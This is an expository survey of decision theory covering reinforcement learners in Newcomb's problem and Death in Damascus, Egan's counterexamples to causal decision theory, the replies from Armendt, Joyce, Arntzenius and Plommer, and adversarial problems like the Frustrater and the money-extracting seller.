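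Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, every act with positive probability under the limiting policy has the highest expected reward given that policy. They assume that the learner takes the acts with the highest estimates with a probability that approaches 1, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true expected rewards under the limiting policy. If another act had a higher expected reward, the learner would eventually discover this and switch to it.

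They call such a policy strongly ratifiable. If we read the policy's probabilities as credences about which act one will choose, this is the condition for a deliberational equilibrium with a perfect predictor, and mixed policies can meet it. Every problem in which rewards vary continuously with the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, by a fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's. In Newcomb's problem, the only one is to always take both boxes, so a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to that policy, which earns 5.

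This result depends on how the predictor works. In Bell and colleagues' model, the predictor predicts the agent's policy, so a one-boxer who tries two-boxing once still finds the money there and records a reward of 15. If the predictor instead predicted each act with fixed accuracy, one-boxing would usually yield 10 and two-boxing 5. That would be an ordinary learning problem, and the same kind of learner would learn to take one box.

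Exploration also matters because a learner that stops trying an act may never correct a bad estimate of it. For such a learner, Bell and colleagues prove only that the acts it still takes must be equally good, and any policy of always taking the same act satisfies that condition. A learner could therefore keep one-boxing indefinitely because it no longer tries two-boxing, much as a Darwin deliberator never reconsiders an act with zero credence.

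### When learners do not settle

The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so it can never converge to this policy. With ε at 0.01 and survival worth 10, the learner earns about 0.2 per trial, compared with 5 for choosing evenly, because Death is nearly always in the city it chooses.

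Softmax learners can do better. Bell and colleagues ran them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only strongly ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, is also the best, averaging 6.67 per trial. In many thousands of simulated runs, the learners reliably converged to this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough.

With three acts, even slow cooling may not produce convergence. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, where the only strongly ratifiable policy takes each act with probability 1/3. Near that policy, acts become more rewarding as the learner takes them more often, so any small imbalance grows. They prove that a learner that explores forever will almost surely fail to converge on this problem if it uses the same learning rate for every act and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences in its estimates.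 A slowly cooled softmax learner meets these conditions.

Bell and colleagues also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each act with the same probability as the learner, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. These are the payoffs of the earlier example with w = 1 and l = 10, where a Darwin deliberator near equal thirds gets about 19 times further from that point with each circuit. They conjecture, without proof, that slowly cooled softmax learners don't converge in this game, and five simulated runs support this.

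In five runs, an ε-greedy learner favoured each act in turn, for longer and longer periods. This lengthening resembles the Darwin deliberator's but has a different cause. The ε-greedy learner's estimates are averages of all its past rewards, so they take more trials to change as its record grows.

A learner whose policy never settles might still take each act a stable fraction of the time. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners that take the currently favoured act with a probability approaching 1, two acts can both keep a positive long-run share only if always taking one earns the same as always taking the other. In the Damascus variant, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so if the shares settle, the learner must choose one city almost all the time. Another of their theorems rules out Damascus for a learner that keeps exploring evenly, because Aleppo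 would look better both while the learner mostly stayed and after it had switched. If its shares settle, such a learner therefore goes to Aleppo almost all the time and earns about 5, while the best policy earns 6.67.

### Choosing whole policies

The learners in these results judge acts one at a time, while the predictor responds to the whole policy. An agent can instead assign values to policies themselves. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent hold several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and rate each policy by its worst expected reward under any of them.

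Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a Newcomb's problem in which one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and 0 if she didn't, while two-boxing pays 11 or 1. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the policy one-boxes with probability p, she predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10(2α − 1) to the expected payoff from the opaque box and gives up the sure 1, so one-boxing is the better policy when α exceeds 0.55. (Lewis's formula for the reliability at which maximizing U and maximizing V start to require different choices gives the same threshold.) The agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. Aryal and colleagues report that it also behaved optimally in symmetric and asymmetric versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

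However, their agent doesn't solve the learning problem that Bell and colleagues raise. In these tests it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so, as Aryal and colleagues say, it had nothing to learn. The result depends on rating policies instead of acts, and doesn't require the worst-case rule. With full knowledge of the problem, any agent that compared policies by their expected reward would choose the same ones.

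Some learners reach similar results from experience. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learner assigns values directly to the policies it chooses and converges to the one with the highest evidential expected utility. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory of learning that uses only the rewards an agent obtains, with no assumptions about what its other options would have yielded. They report that their agents generally choose in line with evidential decision theory in such problems.

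### Many trials and one choice

A value-based learner differs from a causal decision theorist who deliberates slowly. Huttegger contrasts learning from observations, which needs input from outside, with deliberation, which is "pure thinking about a decision problem". The man in Damascus works everything out from the payoffs and his opinion of the appointment book, while the learner starts without either and has to try each act to find out its payoff. The learner's estimates also lag behind its policy because they are built from rewards it received under earlier policies, whereas the man recalculates U from his current credences.

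Failing to converge also affects the man and an ε-greedy learner differently. If the man's credences swing back and forth all night, he has lost time but has not yet chosen a city. The learner chooses a city on every trial, so if it swings between them, it meets Death nearly every time.

The most important difference is that the learner's policy affects the predictions in later trials, whereas the man's leanings are only evidence of what Death has already written. If the learner took one box from now on, later predictors would fill the opaque box, and a causal decision theorist choosing a policy for all those trials in advance would count that as a reason to take one box. The learner takes both because it compares acts under its current policy, and the comparison leaves out the money that a policy of one-boxing would bring. Its convergence to two-boxing is therefore neither evidence that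 causal decision theory recommends two-boxing over many trials nor an argument for taking both boxes in a single trial.

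## What to do when no act is ratifiable

Once the man in Damascus has credence one half in each city, his evaluations give him no reason to change it. But he must be in one of them tomorrow, and he knows that as soon as he settles on one he will wish he had chosen the other. Andy Egan used problems like this to object to causal decision theory. Those who reply to him mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the agent is permitted to do.

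### Egan's counterexamples

Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (*Philosophical Review*, 2007) describes Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

In Arntzenius's numbers, pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul starts with credence 0.01 that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. Conditional on pressing, that credence is 0.9, so once he is sure that he will press, the expected value of pressing is −89.

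The Murder Lesion, discussed earlier in Joyce's version, has the same structure. In Egan's version, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her, but missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She thinks she would very probably hit, but she also knows that most people who shoot have a lesion that makes them more willing to kill and likely to miss.

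Joyce's 2012 figures for this case differ from his earlier ones. Of the people in Mary's position, 20% have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and refraining 0.

So 16% of people have the lesion and shoot, and 8% lack it and shoot. Conditional on shooting, Mary's credence that she has the lesion is therefore 16/24, or 2/3. Conditional on refraining, it is 4/76, or 1/19. If L is her present credence that she has the lesion, then:

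U(shoot) = −30L + 10(1 − L) = 10 − 40L

| Mary's credence that she will shoot | Credence that she has the lesion | U(shoot) | U(refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.24 (start) | 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.32 (equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −16.7 | 0 |

At the start, shooting is the better act. The two acts tie when L is 0.25, which requires a credence in shooting of 9/28, or about 0.32, if the conditional credences stay fixed. (Under Joyce's constrained updating, where Mary instead keeps fixed how likely she is to shoot with the lesion and without it, the figure is 0.275.)

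Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot or for Paul to press. He argues that an agent with two options shouldn't choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He allows exceptions where an unlikely good outcome is good enough to be worth the risk, but he doesn't think these cases qualify. A causal decision theorist who uses Mary's starting credences will still tell her to shoot. Egan blames the feature of U that made it attractive in medical versions of Newcomb's problem, where it ignores correlations that come from a common cause. He had no alternative theory to offer.

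He also describes cases in which the agent has bad news from the start. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that a rabid dog will bite you. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, so that the bite does little harm. Yet if you have no firm opinion about what you will do, you may be confident that poisoning the neighbours' dogs would prevent the bite, and then poisoning them can have the higher U. Similarly, a time traveller who wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria can smuggle it out or try to prevent the fire, which she knows took place.

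### Armendt's Simple Response

Egan describes causal decision theory as telling people to do what has the best expected outcome, "holding fixed our initial views" about the causal structure of the world. Armendt thinks the word "initial" is the mistake. The theory uses the agent's current views. When Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.20, she expects shooting to go well, and shooting has the higher U. If she comes to think she probably has the lesion, she expects shooting to go badly, and refraining then has the higher U. Maximising U doesn't require her, at either time, to do what she then expects to turn out worse.

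Armendt calls this the Simple Response. He adds that anyone who finds shooting obviously irrational has already taken a step of deliberation on Mary's behalf. They notice that a Mary who prefers shooting probably has the lesion, and they judge shooting on that basis. But another step undoes the result, because a Mary who expects to refrain probably lacks the lesion, and for her shooting is worth 7.9. There is no reason in the example to stop deliberating when refraining looks better.

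On Armendt's view, which he calls unadorned causal decision theory, an agent should do whatever has the highest U when her deliberation ends. It may end because she reaches an equilibrium, gets tired, or has something else to do. What Mary should do therefore depends on her credences at that point. She should shoot if she has to act at her starting credences, she should refrain if she has to act when her credence in shooting is one half, and she may do either at equilibrium.

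One might distrust a theory whose advice keeps changing, but Armendt replies that each change responds to new information and doesn't show that the earlier advice was mistaken at the time. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but whether Mary ought to shoot can still depend on when her deliberation is interrupted. That seems acceptable if the interruption is outside her control, because she can only act on the beliefs she has. It is harder to accept if she stops deliberating so that she can shoot, because shooting looks better now and she suspects that it won't if she keeps thinking.

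### Joyce's requirement to use free evidence

Joyce's answer rules out that manoeuvre. As Armendt presents it, Joyce's Full Information principle requires an agent to take any available free information relevant to a decision into account before deciding. Mary's own evaluations provide such information. If she believes that she does what maximises U, finding that shooting is worth 2 is evidence that she will shoot, and so that she has the lesion. She shouldn't act on the figure of 2 until she has taken this evidence into account. At equilibrium she can learn nothing more from her evaluations, and she may choose either of the tied acts.

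Plommer explains why Joyce regards this as a matter of consistent belief. At the start, Mary thinks that only shooting maximises U, but her credence that she will shoot is 0.24. Her credence that she will maximise U is therefore also 0.24, which conflicts with her belief that she is a maximiser. Becoming certain of either act doesn't help, since the other act would then have the higher U. The conflict disappears only when the acts tie, because whatever she does will then maximise U.

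Mary needn't be certain that she maximises for this argument to work. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance she will do whichever act looks better to her. If shooting looked better, her credence in shooting would have to be 0.9, but at that credence refraining looks better. If refraining looked better, her credence in shooting would have to be 0.1, but at that credence shooting looks better. So she still has to end at the credence where the two acts look equally good.

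The argument fails once her trust in herself drops below about 68%. At 65%, she can settle on a credence of 0.35 that she will shoot. Shooting is then worth −0.7, so refraining looks better and continues to. An agent who can't tell how she currently ranks her options is in a different position, because her evaluations give her no evidence.

Reflection also has to be free, and Armendt points out that it rarely is, since the time could go to something else. He expects Joyce to agree that Mary may act before equilibrium if further thought has large enough drawbacks. He suggests that, in general, she should keep deliberating as long as the expected utility of doing so, including the choice it leads to, is at least as great as that of acting now.

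This test gives an awkward result for Mary even if she loses nothing by taking time to think. Suppose she can work out that reflection will leave her with a 9/28 chance of shooting. By her starting credences, shooting at once is worth 2, while reflecting first is worth at most 9/28 × 2, or about 0.64, and less if the lesion makes her more likely to end up shooting. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility doesn't apply here. It requires her present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to have after learning, and Mary expects her credence that she has the lesion to rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

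The justification for Full Information therefore has to be epistemic; it can't be that Mary will do better by her own initial estimate. If she already knows that her evidence will lead her to a credence of 0.25, she has that evidence now, and 0.20 was the wrong credence to calculate with.

### Arntzenius and the agent who is always at equilibrium

Arntzenius goes further and argues that an ideally rational agent would not have the wrong credences at any stage, so she is in deliberational equilibrium all along. On his view, the rounds of recalculation in Skyrms's model only help people see that an equilibrium exists. He calls his view deliberational decision theory and favours the causal version.

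A principle of Bas van Fraassen's, which Arntzenius calls Belief Reflection, supports him here. Under this principle, an agent's current credence in a proposition should equal her expectation of her later credence in it. If Mary can foresee that she will end at 0.25, she violates the principle for as long as she stays at 0.20. The argument doesn't apply to someone who cannot foresee where her deliberation will lead, and most people usually cannot in problems less tidy than this one.

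With Arntzenius's figures, Paul is in equilibrium when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 0.10. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing is still worth 1.) To say what Paul should then do, Arntzenius borrows the term "mixed decision" from game theory, where it usually means a decision to do certain acts with certain probabilities. He tentatively takes it to mean having certain credences in one's acts at the end of a rational deliberation.

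Arntzenius avoids the usual meaning for two reasons. People rarely have a chance device that would choose for them with whatever probabilities they like. And if Paul had one, he would face a different decision problem, with a new option for each of the device's infinitely many settings. But Arntzenius admits that his own reading is odd, because decision theory then evaluates only an agent's credences about her acts. It can be used to criticize Mary for having a credence of 0.5 that she will shoot, but not to evaluate the shooting itself.

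Harper instead counts tossing a coin as an option, which can be ratifiable in Death in Damascus even though going to either city is not. Weirich's *Decision Instability* (1985) describes a version in which Death abandons his appointment book if the man randomises, and finds him wherever he is. Armendt thinks that such penalties only restrict the man's options, but he also warns against claiming to solve a problem by adding options to it. Mary, for example, may have to decide without a coin.

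### What a mixed decision is worth

Plommer's objection to mixed decisions starts from a bet. You have adopted two brothers, Tom and Tim, from an animal shelter that tossed a coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. A friend offers you even odds on Tim's species, with $100 at stake. If Tom turns out to be a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. Either bet would be fair by itself, so the average of their expected values is zero. But you are certain to lose, because the coin toss that determines which bet you make also determines which bet loses.

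A mixed decision can have the same defect. Suppose Mary decides to shoot with probability 9/28, and shooting remains evidence of the lesion even when it results from this decision. If she ends up shooting, the chance that she has the lesion is 2/3, so the mixture is worth

9/28 × (−16.7) + 19/28 × 0 = −5.4

At this point both acts have a value of 0, so their average, the status quo value in Skyrms's model, is also 0. Mary would do better, by her own estimate, to choose either act outright. Plommer proves that the same is true of every mixture in every two-act problem where neither act is ratifiable, as long as the agent's credences in the states conditional on each act don't depend on how she comes to do it. So no mixed decision in such a problem is ratifiable.

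Switching to another mixture doesn't help either. In Plommer's example, a game show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees the contestant won't open, and the contestant gets a $10 bonus for opening box A. The host foresees which box the contestant will actually open, even if the contestant chooses by a mixed decision. The equilibrium probability of opening A is 11/20, where opening either box outright is worth $55 but the mixture is worth only $5.50. Plommer calculates that once a contestant has settled on probability p of opening A, switching to probability q would be worth 10q + 100|p − q| dollars. He assumes that making A more probable never leads the contestant to open B instead. The mixture the contestant has settled on is therefore always the worst one available, and the best alternative is always to open one of the boxes for certain.

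Someone might object that a lesion can't influence how a coin lands, so the result of a mixed decision should provide no further evidence about Mary's brain. Plommer answers that her credence in the lesion would then be the same whether or not she ended up shooting, which contradicts the description of the case. That answer works if her indecision resolves itself inside her head, where the lesion may affect the result. It is less convincing if she hands the choice to a real coin, because her evidence about people who shoot comes from people who didn't toss coins.

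Plommer grants that his objection does not affect Arntzenius's official reading. If a mixed decision is only a set of credences, Mary doesn't perform it, so there is no need to ask what performing it would be worth. Plommer also accepts most of Joyce's answer, including the claim that Mary may choose either act at equilibrium. He disagrees with Joyce about randomising, which Joyce also permits but Plommer thinks fails to maximise U.

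### Whether foreseeable regret rules out an act

Arntzenius wants Mary to avoid decisions that she can foresee regretting, a requirement he names after Édith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". One version, Desire Reflection, applies van Fraassen's idea to desires. It requires the present desirability of something to equal the agent's expectation of its later desirability. Arntzenius relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, which requires that learning new evidence never by itself cause a violation of Desire Reflection.

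He uses it first against evidential decision theory. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold $10, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is 90% reliable, so V is 9 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. Suppose the agent will see the contents after typing in her choice but before anybody carries it out, and that she won't fully trust her memory of what she typed. If she sees that the opaque box is empty, V will be 0 for taking only that box and 1 for taking both. If she sees that it is full, V will be 10 and 11. She therefore prefers one box now but knows that she will later prefer both. U avoids this conflict because it weights outcomes by unconditional credences, and by Belief Reflection her present credence in each state equals her expectation of her later credence in it.

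*Desire Reflection*, a blog post about this argument, starts from the corresponding principle for belief and derives a different principle for desire. On the supposition that an act will later have desirability x, its present desirability should be x. Arntzenius's Newcomb agent obeys this principle, because supposing that she will later value taking both boxes at 11 amounts to supposing that the opaque box is full, and on that supposition V for taking both boxes is 11. So his objection to V depends on comparing an act's present desirability with an average of its later ones.

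Shooting doesn't violate even the averaging version of the principle. At the start, Mary has credence 0.24 that she will learn she is going to shoot, in which case shooting will be worth −16.7, and credence 0.76 that she will learn she is going to refrain, in which case it will be worth 7.9. The average is 2, which is what shooting is worth to her now. She satisfies the principle even though she can see that she will regret either decision, so Arntzenius's complaint about her needs a separate premise about regret.

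Joyce (2009) distinguishes two such premises. Under the strong one, you can't rationally choose an act if you know you will regret choosing it once you do. The weak one rules out such an act only if there is also an alternative that you wouldn't regret choosing. If Mary's only options are shooting and refraining, the strong premise forbids both, while the weak premise forbids neither. The weak premise would require a mixed decision if there were one that she wouldn't regret, but if Plommer is right there is none.

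Arntzenius also defends Weak Desire Reflection by comparing an agent's future self to a friend. If a friend shares your values and starting beliefs but has learned something more, you should follow the friend's advice, and you should trust your better-informed future self in the same way. The comparison fails in Mary's case. A friend who has learned whether Mary will shoot or refrain advises her to do the opposite, and if she followed that advice, what the friend had learned would be false.

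Joyce and Armendt both conclude that an agent may rationally choose an act that she knows she will regret. This seems right for two-act problems like Mary's, because an objection that applies to every option can't favour one of them. An agent who has decided to shoot would gain 16.7 by changing her mind, and one who has decided to refrain would gain 7.9, but neither of the principles Joyce states takes account of this difference in regret. Being at equilibrium only postpones the regret, because, as Plommer observes, once an undecided Mary finds herself doing one of the acts, she learns the same thing about herself as she would have by deciding on it.

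### How much the intuition against shooting counts

Egan reports that some people lack a clear intuition about Mary but that almost everyone thinks Paul shouldn't press the button, though Arntzenius has no strong intuition about the button either way. According to Armendt, Joyce suspects that Egan's framing of the cases and people's aversion to losses may influence these intuitions, since the risky act can end in disaster and refraining leaves things as they are. Armendt prefers his own explanation, that people deliberate for one step and stop. He also notes that the theory doesn't depend on the cases involving murder, and that the outcomes could be small prizes and penalties.

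Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to any existing case against causal decision theory, so anyone whom Newcomb's problem doesn't persuade to reject the theory shouldn't be persuaded by Egan's cases either. Joyce's figures lend this some support. V is −16.7 for shooting and 0 for refraining, so the intuition against shooting agrees with V, as one-boxing does in Newcomb's problem.

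But many of those who share Egan's intuition take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They can point out that two-boxing still looks best to an agent who has decided on it, while shooting doesn't. This explains why they are dissatisfied with shooting, but it gives them no reason to be satisfied with refraining, which also stops looking best once the agent has decided on it.

Egan's oracle is harder to explain away. Suppose a bite is worth −100 without the vaccine and −10 with it, and no bite is worth 0. You have time either to get vaccinated or to poison the dogs, but not both. Conditional on your getting vaccinated, you have credence 0.95 that poisoning the dogs would have prevented the bite. Conditional on your poisoning them, that credence is 0, because you are sure that you will be bitten.

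Neither act is ratifiable, and at equilibrium, where your credence in poisoning the dogs is about 0.05, both acts are worth −10. By Joyce's answer, you may then poison the dogs, even though you are certain that if you do, a rabid dog will bite you and you won't have had the vaccine. Here the intuition doesn't come from stopping deliberation at a convenient point, since you knew about the bite before you began. Causal decision theorists can still insist that the two acts have equal U, but saying that your choice makes no difference is much less comfortable here than in Damascus.

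### Carrying out a decision that one would like to revoke

Plommer raises, but does not solve, the problem of how an agent who has picked an act at equilibrium can carry it out. If Paul sees his hand moving towards the button, he becomes at least slightly more confident that he will press it, and any increase from the equilibrium credence makes not pressing look better. So either Paul's credences stay where they are until it is too late to stop, which Plommer finds implausible, or he goes through with an act he now thinks is inferior.

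The lack of a ratifiable act looks less serious if the time between choosing and acting is short. A man who steps onto a departing ferry has no time to recalculate. But many decisions leave hours between the two, and an agent who keeps evaluating her options in that time hasn't finished deliberating.

The gap between deciding and acting also bears on what decision theory evaluates. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if a causal decision theorist accepts that options are intentions, a view he considers plausible. To illustrate, suppose that at noon Mary considers forming an intention to shoot at one o'clock. If she formed it, she would become confident that she has the lesion, and she would want to drop the intention well before one o'clock. If she foresees this, she shouldn't value the intention at 2, because forming it probably wouldn't lead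 her to shoot. Maximising U over intentions then needn't lead her to shoot, the act Egan calls irrational.

This depends on how firmly an intention commits her to acting. If forming the intention to shoot leads straight to pulling the trigger, it has the same values as shooting, 2 before she forms it and −16.7 afterwards, so her intentions are as unstable as her acts were. Mullen (2018), a doctoral thesis that takes options to be decisions, remarks that on this view it is natural to expect instability in rational deliberation.

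### Where the answers differ in conduct

Armendt sees no great tension between his view and those of Joyce and Arntzenius, and there is little when Mary has time to think and knows what she believes and wants. She ends with credence 0.32 in shooting, the two acts have equal expected utility, and none of the three philosophers would call her irrational for doing either. Joyce would say that she has now met the conditions for a rational choice, while Armendt would say that she is following the same rule that applied at every earlier moment. Arntzenius would assess only her final credences.

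| When Mary has to act | Armendt | Joyce | Arntzenius |
|---|---|---|---|
| At equilibrium, credence 0.32 in shooting | Either act | Either act | Her credences are rational |
| Credence 0.24 in shooting | Shoot | Keep thinking if it is free | Her credences are not rational |
| Credence 0.50 in shooting | Refrain | Keep thinking if it is free | Her credences are not rational |

The views differ in practice when something interrupts Mary's deliberation. Armendt can still tell her what to do. Full Information doesn't specify what she should do once further thought has a downside, though Joyce could then accept Armendt's advice. Arntzenius describes an ideal that she has already failed to meet. People often have to act before they have finished thinking, so Armendt's account is more useful as advice.

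On Joyce's view, someone like Mary will shoot in about 32% of many such choices if her credence of 0.32 in shooting is accurate over them, as she would if she carried out Arntzenius's mixture by chance. Joyce lets her break the tie however she likes, and she might make a habit of refraining. But if she knows about the habit, her credence in shooting falls to zero at the tie, shooting is worth 7.9, and there is no tie to break. Skyrms's lemma implies that an agent who knows that she will maximise U can't also foresee how she will pick when no act is ratifiable.

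Finding the number 0.32 took some algebra, and Armendt doubts that people could do the equivalent in problems with less convenient figures. As a shortcut, he recommends simply picking an option once you see that each one undermines itself and that deliberation is heading for a tie. He thinks all three accounts can endorse this.

Recognising that a problem is of this kind takes a step or two of deliberation. In problems with more than two acts, some acts may be inferior even at equilibrium, so an agent has to exclude those before picking. Mary must also update her credences to reflect what she has recognised before she picks. If she picks refraining while her credence that she has the lesion is still 0.20, she chooses the act with the lower current U, which Armendt's own rule forbids.

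Arntzenius and Armendt differ more over what to do in problems with several equilibria. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is in an equilibrium with the highest utility available. In the earlier case of the benevolent predictor, who put 10 in box A or 6 in box B, such an agent is sure she will take A. Under Armendt's rule, an agent with good evidence that she will take B should take B, even though its prize is smaller.

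## Costly choices that deliberation cannot correct

When causal decision theory recommends that Mary shoot, its defenders can reply that she hasn't finished deliberating. This defence works only if the safer act has the highest U at some credences. Deliberation changes only the agent's credences in her acts and in the states. If an act has a lower U than some alternative at every combination of credences, deliberation cannot make it look best, and every deliberational equilibrium gives it a credence of zero.

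In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always beats one-boxing by $1,000. In other problems, a safe option always has lower causal expected utility than one of two risky options, but which one depends on what the agent expects to do. Agents who take either risky option do badly on average, and they know this before they choose.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an agent who may take one of two opaque boxes or an envelope containing $40. Yesterday a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, put $100 in the boxes. He put all of it in one box if he expected her to take the other, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope.

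| | Predicted box A | Predicted box B | Predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Let a, b and e be her credences that he predicted box A, box B and the envelope. Then, with utility proportional to money:

U(box A) = 100b + 50e

U(box B) = 100a + 50e

The two values add up to 100(a + b + e), which is 100. So at least one box is always worth 50 or more to her, and the envelope is worth only 40.

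Suppose the Frustrater is 90% reliable and splits his errors evenly between the two wrong predictions. People who take a box then average 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50, while people who take the envelope get $40. If all his errors named the other box, people who take a box would average $10.

An agent who follows the Darwin rule can be drawn towards the envelope for a while. Suppose she starts with credence 0.9 in taking box A and 0.05 in each of the other acts. Box A is then worth about 14 to her, box B about 86, and the envelope 40, while her status quo value is about 19. Because the envelope is worth more than the status quo, her credence in taking it rises to 0.11 in the first round. But as her credence in taking box A falls, her status quo value climbs past 40. Her credence in taking the envelope then falls, eventually by about a fifth every round, and she ends up evenly split between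 the boxes.

Her credence in the envelope also goes to zero from any other starting point that gives both boxes some credence. Under the continuous Darwin rule, the ratio of her credence in the envelope to the geometric mean of her credences in the two boxes shrinks at the rate (50 − 40)/SQ. Since SQ can't exceed 100, the ratio goes to zero.

At the even split, she expects each box to contain $50 on average, but she expects to leave with $7.50. These expectations are consistent because the box she takes will probably be the empty one.

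Spencer and Wells think that an ideally rational agent must take the envelope. They also think she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they aren't defending V. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems into one to show how hard it is to reconcile these verdicts.

Spencer and Wells pair the Frustrater with a case about a firefighter who has lost her notes. She remembers that entering a burning building by the middle door has a U of 9, and that one outer door has a U of 10 and the other a U of 0, but she has forgotten which is which. She should use the middle door, although it doesn't maximise U. The comparison with the envelope is imperfect, because the firefighter could expect only 5 from picking an outer door blindly, while an agent who picked a box blindly could expect 50, which is more than the envelope contains.

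This is also why Spencer and Wells rule out randomising. They suppose that the agent can't do it, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes it. If she could choose between the boxes by tossing a coin that he couldn't predict, she would get $50 on average however he had filled them.

### Dicing with Death

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), the man in Damascus can toss a fair coin to choose between the two cities. Death can't predict whether he will use the coin or how it will land, which makes it the safe option. According to Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (2025), Ahmed finds it obvious that the man should use the coin and be willing to pay for it.

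Suppose survival is worth 10, the appointment book is 90% reliable, and the coin costs 1. The values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one is always worth 5 or more. The coin is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. At equilibrium the man values each city at 5 and turns the coin down, as he would at any price above zero. Yet men who pay for the coin average 4, compared with 1 for those who choose a city unaided, since only one in ten of them survives.

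Solomon doubts that the coin is a good buy. For all the man knows, his chance of dying in Aleppo is already either 1 or 0, depending on what is in the book. The coin replaces that chance with one half, which helps him if the chance was 1 and hurts him if it was 0. If he thinks the two cases equally likely, he should be indifferent to a free coin and refuse an expensive one.

This is a fair account of how things look to an undecided man. But Solomon describes the credence of one half as conditional on the man's choosing Aleppo, when it is his unconditional credence that the book names Aleppo. With a 90% reliable book, the man's credence that he will die in Aleppo, given that he chooses it, is 0.9. Saying that the unconditional credence should guide him restates causal decision theory, so it can't persuade someone who objects to the theory because of this case.

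### A seller who profits from causal decision theorists

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) apply the same structure to a sale. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

Whatever she predicted, at least one box contains $3. The buyer's credences that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. For that box, U is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while buying nothing is worth zero, so he buys. But given that he buys a particular box, the chance that it contains money is only 0.25, and he loses 25 cents on average. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth less than $1.

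| Problem | Safe option and its value | Least value of the better risky option | Average for people who take a risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Frustrater | Envelope, 40 | 50 | 7.50 |
| Dicing with Death | Coin costing 1, 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Adversarial offer | Buy nothing, 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Joyce's requirement to use all free evidence doesn't help in any row, because the agent still rejects the safe option at equilibrium.

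A causal decision theorist might deny that anyone could predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 51% accuracy, she could use $2.02. The buyer would then expect to gain at least a cent but would lose about a cent on average. People are often this predictable even when being predictable is against their interests. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

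The buyer could avoid the expected loss by choosing between the boxes with an unpredictable coin, but under causal decision theory he never has a reason to prefer the coin. The theory permits tossing one when the boxes tie, but it also permits breaking the tie alphabetically, which makes him easy to predict. The seller can discourage randomising by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it then has a U of about −$1, so he will buy a box outright, however he breaks ties.

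### Whether average winnings are a fair test

Two-boxers explain why they end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor gave them less to choose from. That explanation fails in the Frustrater, because the two boxes contain $100 in total whoever is choosing. The envelope contains $40, and the boxes usually contain $0 and $100 for a person who takes a box, and $50 each for a person who takes the envelope.

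Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that average winnings can mislead, since every decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that pays people simply for following the rival. But they think their buyer's loss is more serious, because he could have avoided it by refusing to buy. Such losses also matter in practice. Sellers have an incentive to make adversarial offers, whereas someone might ignore Newcomb's problem on the grounds that nobody will ever face it.

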